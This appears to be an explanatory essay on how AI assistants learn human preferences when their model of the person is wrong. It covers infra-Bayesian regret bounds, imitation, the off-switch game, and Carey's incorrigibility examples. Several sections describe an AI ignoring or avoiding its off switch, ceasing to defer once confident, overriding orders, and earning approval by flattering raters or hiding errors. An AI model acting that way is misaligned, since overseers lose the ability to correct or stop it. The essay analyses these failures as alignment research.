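Suppose Nadia has soup on every even-numbered day, and on odd days she chooses in a way that no computer program could predict. We would expect a good learner to get at least the even days right, but this is hard to prove for a Bayesian learner, because each of its hypotheses has to give probabilities for the odd days too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that an ideal learner becomes sure that she will have soup on even days. This learner considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, and no computer could run it. Their proof left open whether it would learn the right probability if she had soup on a random 80% of even days.

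Kosoy and Appel's approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism, lets the hypothesis "soup on even days" make no prediction about odd days. A hypothesis gives the learner a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions treated as one belief. The set is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is true if the real probabilities always lie in the set, even if they change from day to day or depend on what the learner did earlier.

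The learner judges each action by the worst member of the set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the rule as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\nu \in \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}\,[\,r(a,b)\,]$$

where $\kappa$ is the credal set, $\nu$ is one of its members, $b$ is the outcome and $r$ is the reward.

Suppose an assistant can either act on its own or ask Nadia first. Acting is worth +1 if she approves and −3 if she doesn't, and asking is worth 0. If she approves with probability $p$, acting is worth

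$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

on average. If the assistant knows only that $p$ is at least 70%, the worst case for acting is −0.2, so it asks. If it knows that $p$ is at least 80%, the worst case is +0.2, so it acts. A Bayesian assistant that considers every value from 70% to 100% equally likely would treat $p$ as 85% and act, expecting +0.4.

People sometimes make similar choices. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people value a \$100 bet on red and a \$100 bet on black equally within each urn, but they pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No single probability of red can explain this, since the two bets on each urn should be worth \$100 together. A credal set in which the chance of red is anywhere from 40% to 60% makes each bet on the unknown urn worth \$40 in the worst case. An agent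 that values bets this way can also gain by flipping a fair coin to choose the colour, because the bet is then worth \$50 whatever the urn contains.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cooks and cleans in a home. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but Appel and Kosoy think only a set of distributions can describe people's behaviour. People's behaviour may also depend on how the robot has treated them.

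### How quickly such a learner improves

Regret has a weaker meaning here than in an agnostic guarantee. It is the difference between what the learner earns and what it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, assuming the worst case that hypothesis allows. Suppose the assistant considers three hypotheses: that Nadia approves at least 70%, at least 80%, or at least 90% of the time. If she actually approves 95% of the time, all three are true. Under them, the assistant can guarantee 0 (by asking), 0.2 and 0.6 per step, respectively. As Appel and Kosoy point out, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must do about as well as the best of these guarantees, so the assistant will average at least about 0.6.

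Kosoy illustrates her 2024 result with the example of a city's traffic lights. The number of people who go out for the evening is steady on average, but how they divide between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the division open. Under conditions that this example meets, her algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of days. Over a hundred times as many days, total regret grows about tenfold, so the average regret per day falls to about a tenth.

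In 2025, Appel and Kosoy improved the result with a regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, rather than with the square of that number, as in Kosoy's bound. They also proved a bound for tasks in which each attempt involves several steps. It grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew with the number of attempts to the power 2/3. For a million attempts, leaving other factors aside, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

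Their learning method works like a prediction market. The market publishes forecasts, and a bettor for each hypothesis bets against any forecast that falls outside that hypothesis's credal set. The forecasts are set so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The forecasts therefore can't keep falling outside a true hypothesis's credal set, because its bettor would eventually own more than that total.

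The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Suppose one hypothesis is that Nadia approves at least 70% of the time. If she actually approves 80% of the time and the market forecasts 90%, the forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor backing that hypothesis has nothing to bet on, but the assistant will be too optimistic.

With a million hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the market's total error over all rounds stays below about 19, where each round contributes at most 1. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With one hypothesis for each of $2^{10^{14}}$ possible brains, it would be about $7 \times 10^{13}$, which is too large to be useful. The approach therefore helps with a human overseer only if far fewer partial descriptions are enough.

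Appel and Kosoy's algorithms aren't computationally efficient. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak published an efficient algorithm for a special case. In this case, the options and outcomes are points in a ball, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Regret again grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, and no algorithm can do much better. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so these very probably have no efficient algorithm.

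Regret bounds like these also assume that no mistake is permanent. If one of two buttons leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting loss, and the learner doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

### An assistant that wastes money without regret

David Matolcsi, who wrote an explanation of the theory during a research scholarship, concluded that its general guarantees are currently "pretty weak". His main examples are learners that have low regret under every hypothesis but still behave foolishly.

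Suppose a late delivery costs €10 whatever the assistant does, and the assistant can also throw away €1 a day for no reason. Each of its hypotheses gives a range for the daily chance of a late delivery. The assistant throws away €1 a day for as long as late and punctual days strictly alternate, then stops for good. If a hypothesis limits the chance of lateness to 99%, perfect alternation is very unlikely to last, so the expected waste is small. If a hypothesis allows more than 99%, the worst case is a late delivery nearly every day, at about €10 a day, while alternation costs only €6 a day on average, including the waste. So the assistant has low regret under every hypothesis, yet if deliveries do alternate, it will throw away €1 a day forever.

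Adding the hypothesis that deliveries alternate would fix this case, but another pattern could cause the same trouble. Matolcsi shows that a partial hypothesis can help here. Suppose deliveries are late except on days whose number is divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, which makes about 61% of them late. No simple model produces this pattern, but the assistant might consider a hypothesis that deliveries are punctual on every fourth and every ninth day, with anything possible on the others. Under that hypothesis, an assistant that never wastes money loses at most €6.67 a day. One that wastes €1 a day whenever it sees the pattern could lose €7.08 a day, which would give it substantial regret, so a learner with low regret can't behave this way.

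A worst-case guarantee also causes a problem when things go better than the worst case. Suppose the assistant's only hypothesis is that Nadia approves at least 80% of the time, and she really approves 95%. Acting then earns 0.8 per step, while the guarantee requires only 0.2, so the assistant can waste the other 0.6 without any regret. In Matolcsi's example, an agent knows that a hot stove always burns its hand. If it finds a coin on a sunny day, it is already doing better than its guarantee, so it has no reason to avoid touching the stove.

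One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses such as "everything unrelated to the stove costs me at most a certain amount on average". Matolcsi objects that somebody has to choose the period to average over. If good and bad spells keep getting longer, they would eventually contradict the hypothesis for any fixed period. If the period is the agent's whole life, a similar hypothesis could be that the stove burns people for half their lives and then turns things to gold, and the agent would have to spend half its life testing this.

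A commenter on his post conceded that low regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but pointed out that natural low-regret algorithms pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy for it. They would therefore touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is a good answer for those algorithms, but the good behaviour comes from the algorithm, and the regret bound doesn't establish it.

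Matolcsi still thinks the theory improves on the classical one, which gives no guarantee outside the class. He suspects that the hypotheses would have to be very detailed to exclude foolish behaviour in the real world, and he doubts they would fit into an agent smaller than its environment. If they didn't fit, the original difficulty with exact models would return. Nobody has shown how much detail is enough for an overseer.

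### Preparing for the worst about what someone wants

Other critics doubt that worst-case reasoning suits value learning. One commenter on Kosoy's work argued that which utility function makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions, and that the right one for a worst-case agent may look strange to people. Suppose Nadia would want the assistant to act when it knows only that she approves at least 70% of the time. With her true payoffs, a worst-case agent asks instead. To make it act, a designer could lower the penalty for an unwanted action from 3 to 2, since $0.7 - 2 \times 0.3 = +0.1$. The agent would then behave as she wants, but the penalty would be lower than her true one. If she inspected it and changed it back to 3, the agent's behaviour would get worse. This matters for any scheme in which people check what an AI has learned about their values.

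Another commenter said they expect good luck as well as bad from things they can't control. Worst-case reasoning can accommodate this, because a hypothesis can limit how bad things get. If Nadia approves at least 90% of the time and the learner considers that hypothesis, the learner has to do about as well as the hypothesis allows.

The criticism is stronger when the values are uncertain. If every reward function remains possible, tea and coffee have the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one. If the designer keeps only a few candidates, but one is a Nadia who can't bear to receive a lunch she didn't ask for, that candidate alone could stop the assistant from ever ordering lunch unasked. A Bayesian learner would give that candidate little weight if it was unlikely.

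### High reward without knowing what the person wants

In all three papers on credal sets, the designer supplies the reward as a function of the learner's actions and observations. The learner knows what counts as success but is uncertain about how people will behave. Kosoy treats values that an agent can't observe directly as a separate problem, and notes that learning guarantees are harder to establish for them.

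A developer could make approval the reward, as in the example where the assistant acts or asks. The algorithm would then be guaranteed to get plenty of approval, whether Nadia approves because the work is good or because the log hides the errors. For example, an algorithm with very low regret on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings would have been very good at flattering them.

Even when approval is a fair measure, low regret doesn't show that the learner has the right idea of the person. An assistant that thinks Nadia approves at least 76% of the time and one that thinks she approves at least 99% both act every time, so they earn the same. Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about their own algorithm. If the environment never behaves in some of the ways that the true hypothesis allows, the learner can't discover that those ways are possible, but it can still achieve low regret.

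### Imitating a person who is in the class

A learner that copies the person doesn't need a known reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved a guarantee for such a learner in 2021, in a setting where nothing resets and one mistake could change everything that follows. Their learner keeps a set of plausible policies for the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

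Suppose one candidate has Nadia taking the train for 90% of her trips and flying for 10%, and another has her taking the train for 60% and flying for 40%. The assistant books the train with probability 60% and a flight with probability 10%, and asks her the remaining 30% of the time. If the first candidate is right, she flies on $10\% + 30\% \times 10\% = 13\%$ of trips, 1.3 times as often as she would have chosen. If the second is right, she flies on 22% of trips, well below the 40% she would have chosen.

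If the true policy is among the plausible candidates and the assistant asks the overseer with probability $q$, no action becomes more than $1 + q$ times as likely as it would be if she were in charge. If the assistant asks with probability at most 1% at each of 100 steps, these factors multiply to at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. Something she would have done with a probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most about 2.7 in a million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the assistant asks less and less often as it gathers data.

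The guarantee holds only if the prior gives the person's actual policy nonzero probability (a "grain of truth"). If Nadia flies on 1% of trips and the prior contains only the two candidates above, the assistant books her a flight at least ten times as often as she would choose to fly. Imitation also reproduces her mistakes, such as taking the preselected coffee.

### A person who is still finding out what she likes

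Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, don't require an exact candidate. They consider a person who is also learning, such as a new user of a film service who tries many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. They mainly assume that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, approaches zero over time. She can explore in any way that achieves this.

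The service can then simply predict that the best choice is whatever she chose last time. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, the service's total loss is at most 1 more than her own. For example, suppose she tries ten genres ten times each and then watches only thrillers. Her total loss is at most 90, and the service's is at most 91. If the best choice depends on the situation, the service copies what she last did in the same situation, and its extra loss is at most 1 per situation.

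However, they also prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn her reward function from this behaviour. For any algorithm, there is a no-regret learner for whom the algorithm's error doesn't shrink with time. If a user has settled on thrillers, her record may not show what she would like next best, and the same is true of a person who never errs.

The researchers get a stronger result by assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$, using her current estimates of how much she likes things, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. She then still occasionally chooses less-liked films, and a learner that counts how often she picks each genre can recover her reward function, provided it already knows the sum of the values. This learner also depends on the formula being right. The researchers conjecture that some algorithm can match her choice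 probabilities at a good rate, but they haven't proved it.

No-regret learning is a weaker assumption than an exact behavioural model, but it can still be false. For example, if the app always preselects coffee, Nadia loses 0.5 on 90% of days and never improves. Over 1,000 lunches she loses about 450, and an assistant that copies her last choice may lose 451. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the assistant does about as badly as she does.

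### Pursuing the person's goals better than she can

Kosoy's alignment proposal aims for *superimitation*, in which an AI takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively than a copy would. Her version for aligning an AI with a user is now called Computational Superimitation (COSI). She previously called it PreDCA and then Physicalist Superimitation.

She proposes calling an AI approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI may know more than the user, but if it starts from the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence, it will make better decisions by the user's own standards. For example, an assistant that shares Nadia's beliefs about strikes and also reads the strike notices can tell when to buy a refundable ticket.

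The proposal has four main steps:

1. The AI considers hypotheses about which computations the universe is running. Kosoy treats people as computations too, so these hypotheses cover people as well as the AI's surroundings.
2. It uses her measure of agency to find which of those computations are agents.
3. It identifies the user by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with one person who can see its output and whom it can observe, the two influence each other much more directly than the AI and anyone else do.
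4. It infers the user's utility function and beliefs, and acts on them using more computing power than she has.

In step 3, the AI uses only the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it has no incentive to change what she wants. Kosoy warns that nothing else in the room should count as an agent.

No theorem yet covers a complete version of this. The first step has a mathematical framework, but Kosoy describes the whole protocol as informal, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Finding the utility function depends on the agency measure, and nobody has yet proved that this measure determines a unique function.

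Getting the beliefs right depends on another informal conjecture, that two agents of the kind Kosoy's theory describes will reach similar conclusions if they share a universe, start with similar beliefs and see mostly the same evidence. Ordinary agents that treat their own observations as special can fail to do this. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, she has more reason to suspect that someone is simulating the world for her benefit, so their beliefs may end up very different. Kosoy argues that the agents in her theory would avoid this, because a simulation detailed enough to fool Alice would also contain Bob, and he would take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as she does.

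She acknowledges that it is unclear whether a human user is an agent of that kind. The proposal doesn't need a candidate that matches the user exactly, but it needs the user to be enough like the theory's agents for the measure to find the right goals.

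## Whether asking and deferring make up for a wrong human model

An AI with an approximate model of a person could ask her what she wants and stop when she objects. Russell and his colleagues argue that an AI unsure of a person's values will have a reason to do both. But the AI uses its model of her to decide whether asking is worthwhile, and that model may be wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an assistant with a plan that is worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$ and the assistant doesn't, but it wants whatever is best for her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the plan or switches the assistant off. Switching off is worth 0 to her in either case.

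Suppose Nadia's assistant finds a cheaper flight that leaves earlier. It thinks there is a 60% chance that changing flights is worth 4 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −4. Changing without asking is worth 0.8 on average. If the assistant asks, and Nadia always decides correctly, she allows the good change and stops the bad one, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be good or bad.

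Real people make mistakes, so suppose Nadia decides correctly with probability $r$, and the assistant is right about the plan with probability $p$. Asking is then worth $4(p + r - 1)$ and acting is worth $4(2p - 1)$, so the assistant gains $4(r - p)$ by asking instead of acting. The table shows this gain.

| The assistant's confidence in its plan | Nadia is always right | Nadia is right 90% of the time | Nadia is right 70% of the time |
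|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −0.36 | −1.16 |

With these payoffs, the assistant should ask exactly when Nadia is more likely to be right than it is, so it shouldn't always ask. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be wrong to offer the toddler an off switch.

In their main model, the person follows the Boltzmann formula, and the assistant's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain from asking is

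$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{override})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows a plan worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and an override is a decision that reverses what the assistant would have done. The first term is the value of what she knows, and the second is the cost of being interrupted at random. With $\beta = 1$ and a plan that looks worth 1 on average, asking gains about 0.2 if $\sigma$ is 2 and loses about 0.2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

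In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when it was exactly as unsure as its evidence justified. Extra doubt, which a designer might add so that the assistant always asks, made it defer more and achieve less. The loss was steeper when the assistant had more options to choose from.

### Deference that runs out

These results assume the assistant's belief about $U$ is reasonable. A learner whose hypothesis class does not include the truth can become almost certain of a wrong value. After 100 lunches with coffee preselected, Nadia's assistant believes she prefers coffee by 2.2, give or take 0.33, but she prefers tea by 0.5.

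Suppose it could ask her before each order. It expects her answers to be as noisy as her lunches, so it thinks she would say "tea" by mistake 10% of the time. In the formula, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.11 and the average slope is about 0.09, which gives

$$\Delta \approx 0.11 \times 0.09 - 2.2 \times 0.1 \approx -0.21$$

It therefore orders coffee without asking. If she cancels the order, it will mostly put that down to one of her mistakes.

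A designer could tell the AI that direct answers are more reliable than taps on an app. But even if it trusted her answers completely, it would expect almost no benefit from asking, because it puts the chance that she prefers tea at about one in tens of billions. The slightest inconvenience to her would outweigh that benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that defers to a person because it is uncertain has no reason to let her stop it once it expects to learn nothing more from her. This does little harm if the AI has reached the right answer, but if the right answer was never among its hypotheses, it stops deferring while it is still wrong.

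The AI may also learn about her in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result assumes her decision is the only source of information about $U$. If there are other sources, the AI might have a reason to disable the switch, learn about $U$ from them and then decide for itself.

An AI that is certain about a person's values can also have reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know facts about the world that the AI lacks, so an off switch is useful even if the AI knows her values exactly. This is a good reason for Nadia's assistant to ask about a meeting that isn't in her calendar, but it becomes weaker as an AI comes to know more than its overseer. A learner that plans for the worst case in a credal set would keep asking for longer, provided the set still includes the possibility that Nadia prefers tea.

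### Orders that the assistant can't make sense of

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask when an assistant should override an order. Their assistant uses a person's orders to infer what she wants, then does what seems best for her. If its model is right, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. But it sometimes disobeys her, because in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her.

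They then gave the assistant the wrong list of things she might care about. In their simulations, each order was a choice among ten actions, and her true preferences depended on ten features. An assistant that also considered irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. An assistant missing some of the ten features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

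Suppose an assistant knows only the prices of three train tickets, which are €20, €40 and €60. Nadia orders the €40 ticket because that train has a quiet carriage. Judged by price alone, the €20 ticket is best if she prefers to spend less, the €60 ticket is best if she prefers to spend more, and all three are equally good if she doesn't care about price. The €40 ticket is never the single best choice, so the assistant might overrule her however often she orders it.

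Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. If an assistant picks the reward function that makes her first order most probable, it should nearly always agree with that order. So it obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether it would have made the same choice. If it often disagrees, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the train example, it would agree only about a third of the time, because it would pick at random among three tickets that look equal. In their simulations, this assistant did better than the one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

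They also found that an assistant of this kind takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is. The theoretically optimal assistant, which averages over everything the person might want, doesn't have this property. An assistant with a wrong model may therefore do better with the cruder method.

### An error that her instructions can't correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a wrong model can remove an assistant's incentive to obey altogether. In his example, a person is equally likely to be either of two types, and only she knows which. A risky plan is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, while a safe plan is worth 1 to both. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the assistant think the risky plan is worth 54 to the second type.

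The faulty assistant is as unsure about her type as a working one would be, but it believes the risky plan is best for both types, so nothing she says can change its choice. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and she is the second type, and she loses 50. Her average loss from these cases is 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the assistant.

Carey then tries several ways of adding an off switch.

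| Design of the assistant | What a faulty assistant does | Can she gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey the switch | Ignores the switch | No |
| Its code forces it to obey | Stops | Yes, by 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid situations where she can reach the switch | Avoids them | No |
| It also earns a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does a working assistant | No |
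| Stopping earns it as much as it expected from carrying on | Stops if avoiding the switch costs it a little, but avoids the switch if that pays a little | Only if avoiding the switch has a cost |

The theorems about deference don't cover these cases because they assume the assistant has the right beliefs about what she wants. Carey argues that errors in the prior or the discount rate could cause similar problems. He chose his numbers to make the point. If the second type lost 10 instead of 50 from the risky plan, the assistant would be worth having even if its switch didn't work.

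He also describes a case that the test of Milli and colleagues wouldn't catch. Suppose the assistant's software treats refundable and non-refundable tickets as the same item, and buys the non-refundable one whenever it acts by itself. Nadia orders a refundable ticket ten times. All ten orders match the assistant's predictions, so it passes the test and from then on buys her the wrong ticket. If it confused the instruction to shut down with another instruction in the same way, she could no longer stop it.

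Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small piece of code that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if everything else the AI believes is wrong. The AI also needs a reason to leave the mechanism in place, and his examples show that this is harder to achieve.

### A person who doesn't know the answer

In the off-switch game, the person knows what the plan is worth to her. Armstrong objects to this assumption in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*. He imagines an AI that asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and when the AI asks if she is sure, she says yes. If the AI assumes she knows her own reward function, it can treat her answer as confirmed and try to make her as much money as possible.

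Armstrong thinks people have partial preferences that make sense in familiar situations. Money goes together with comfort, security and respect in ordinary life, so a person who says "money" may mean all of them. An AI that understood this would ask about cases where a person has money without the rest, such as having plenty of money but nothing to buy and no friends.

His suggestion is sensible, but it makes asking less like looking up a fact. If Nadia has never thought about a question, her answer may depend on how the assistant words it or which example it gives first. The assistant then needs to model how she forms an opinion as well as how she reports one.

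### Pushes that a robot can't explain

A Bayesian learner works out which of its hypotheses is best, and it can also check whether any of them is good. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that made this check while it carried a cup and a person pushed the arm to correct it.

Suppose she wants the cup further from her body, and the robot has no concept of distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues have the robot work out the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. If her push took much more effort than that, she was probably trying to do something else. The robot's estimate of how well it understands her is

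$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u$ is her push, $u^*$ is the gentlest equivalent, and $k$ is the number of joints she can push on. For an arm with seven joints, if her effort $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 10 and the gentlest push needs 9.5, $\hat\beta$ is 7. If the gentlest needs only 3, $\hat\beta$ is 0.5. The robot turns this into a probability that the push was about something it knows, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower the probability, the less it learns from the push.

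In the first study, 12 people pushed a robot arm that wasn't learning. Their pushes produced significantly higher values of $\hat\beta$ when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The cautious learner had significantly lower regret than one that treated every push as reliable when the robot's model lacked the feature being corrected, but the difference was not significant when the model included it.

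Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the cautious robot as significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. We would expect this, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. The study had only 12 participants, and ten of them had technical backgrounds.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea by having the robot infer $\beta$ along with the reward function. If $\beta$ is low under every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. In one example, a simulated person demonstrated perfectly how to keep a cup away from someone's body. The robot considered only efficiency, the table and a laptop, so it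 assigned almost equal probability to every hypothesis and inferred the lowest possible $\beta$.

The robot can't tell from a low $\beta$ whether its model is missing something or the person is careless, but in either case it should be slow to act on what it has inferred. A more serious limitation is that a wrong model can fit well. Bobu and colleagues note that as a robot considers more hypotheses, it becomes more likely to explain an input that was really about something else, and it may need much more input before every explanation fails. So although the extra features that Milli and colleagues recommend make an assistant more obedient, they can also hide a gap in its model. No amount of input helps with the preselected coffee, because the wrong model explains it perfectly.

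### Turning a diagnosis into questions

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) at MIT had robots ask about what they had not understood. They start from the fact that people can't attend to everything when they demonstrate a task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup level every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

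Their model gives each feature its own $\beta$. A feature with a $\beta$ of zero has no effect on her demonstrations, so any value she might place on it fits them equally well. The robot uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much each feature would vary if she were attending to it, and looks for features that vary more than that. It uses a language model to leave out those that are unlikely to matter. The robot then tells her, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. Merker and colleagues report that this recovered people's reward functions significantly better than asking at random or collecting more demonstrations.

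In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which she prefers. Before it asks, it discards what it inferred about the features she neglected, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulations with one or two neglected features, this robot scored 13.0% higher after five questions than a robot that kept all its earlier conclusions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

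Twelve people then answered ten questions per task under each of four conditions. Discarding the misleading conclusions and telling people which feature to think about each improved the result significantly, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly listed a feature as neglected discarded good information and started from a worse position.

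Focusing on a single feature can also hurt learning. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that directed attention to it improved at first and then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant said she wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature.

These robots can ask about the laptop because "distance to the laptop" is already one of their features. The robot whose features left out distance from people could detect that something was wrong, but it couldn't ask about that distance. A language model that suggests features could make the list much longer, and the person could add to it herself. Neither helps when she doesn't know that something affects her choices, such as which drink the app preselects.

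### When an approximate model is good enough

A feature missing from the model does little harm while it stays near its usual value. Suppose an assistant knows that Nadia cares about price and journey time, but not that she cares about sleep. If it picks one of tomorrow's five flights, all leaving between 8 and 11 a.m., she will sleep about as well whichever it picks. If it searches everything on sale for the cheapest way to make a year of trips, it will find the 4 a.m. departures and the nights on airport benches, which are cheap because other people care about sleep. With the same model, a more powerful search makes this second result worse.

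How often the person can correct the assistant matters as much. Nadia loses 0.5 per lunch if the assistant orders coffee when she prefers tea. If she looks over the orders every Friday and can change them, she loses 2.5 before she can correct the mistake. If the assistant signs a ten-year contract for coffee on her behalf, she loses about 1,250, and her complaint comes too late. She also has to be able to see the mistake, unlike the raters whose assistant hid its installation errors, and the assistant has to act on her complaint instead of treating it as noise.

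A developer can therefore reasonably accept an approximate human model for an assistant that does a narrow job, chooses among familiar options and stops when told to, especially if the stop command doesn't depend on the model. An approximate model is much harder to justify for an AI that pursues long-term goals with little supervision. Such an AI can reach situations that nobody has given it feedback about, and many of its actions will be hard to undo. Its designers can't count on it to ask before making its worst mistakes, because it will ask only when its own model leaves it uncertain.
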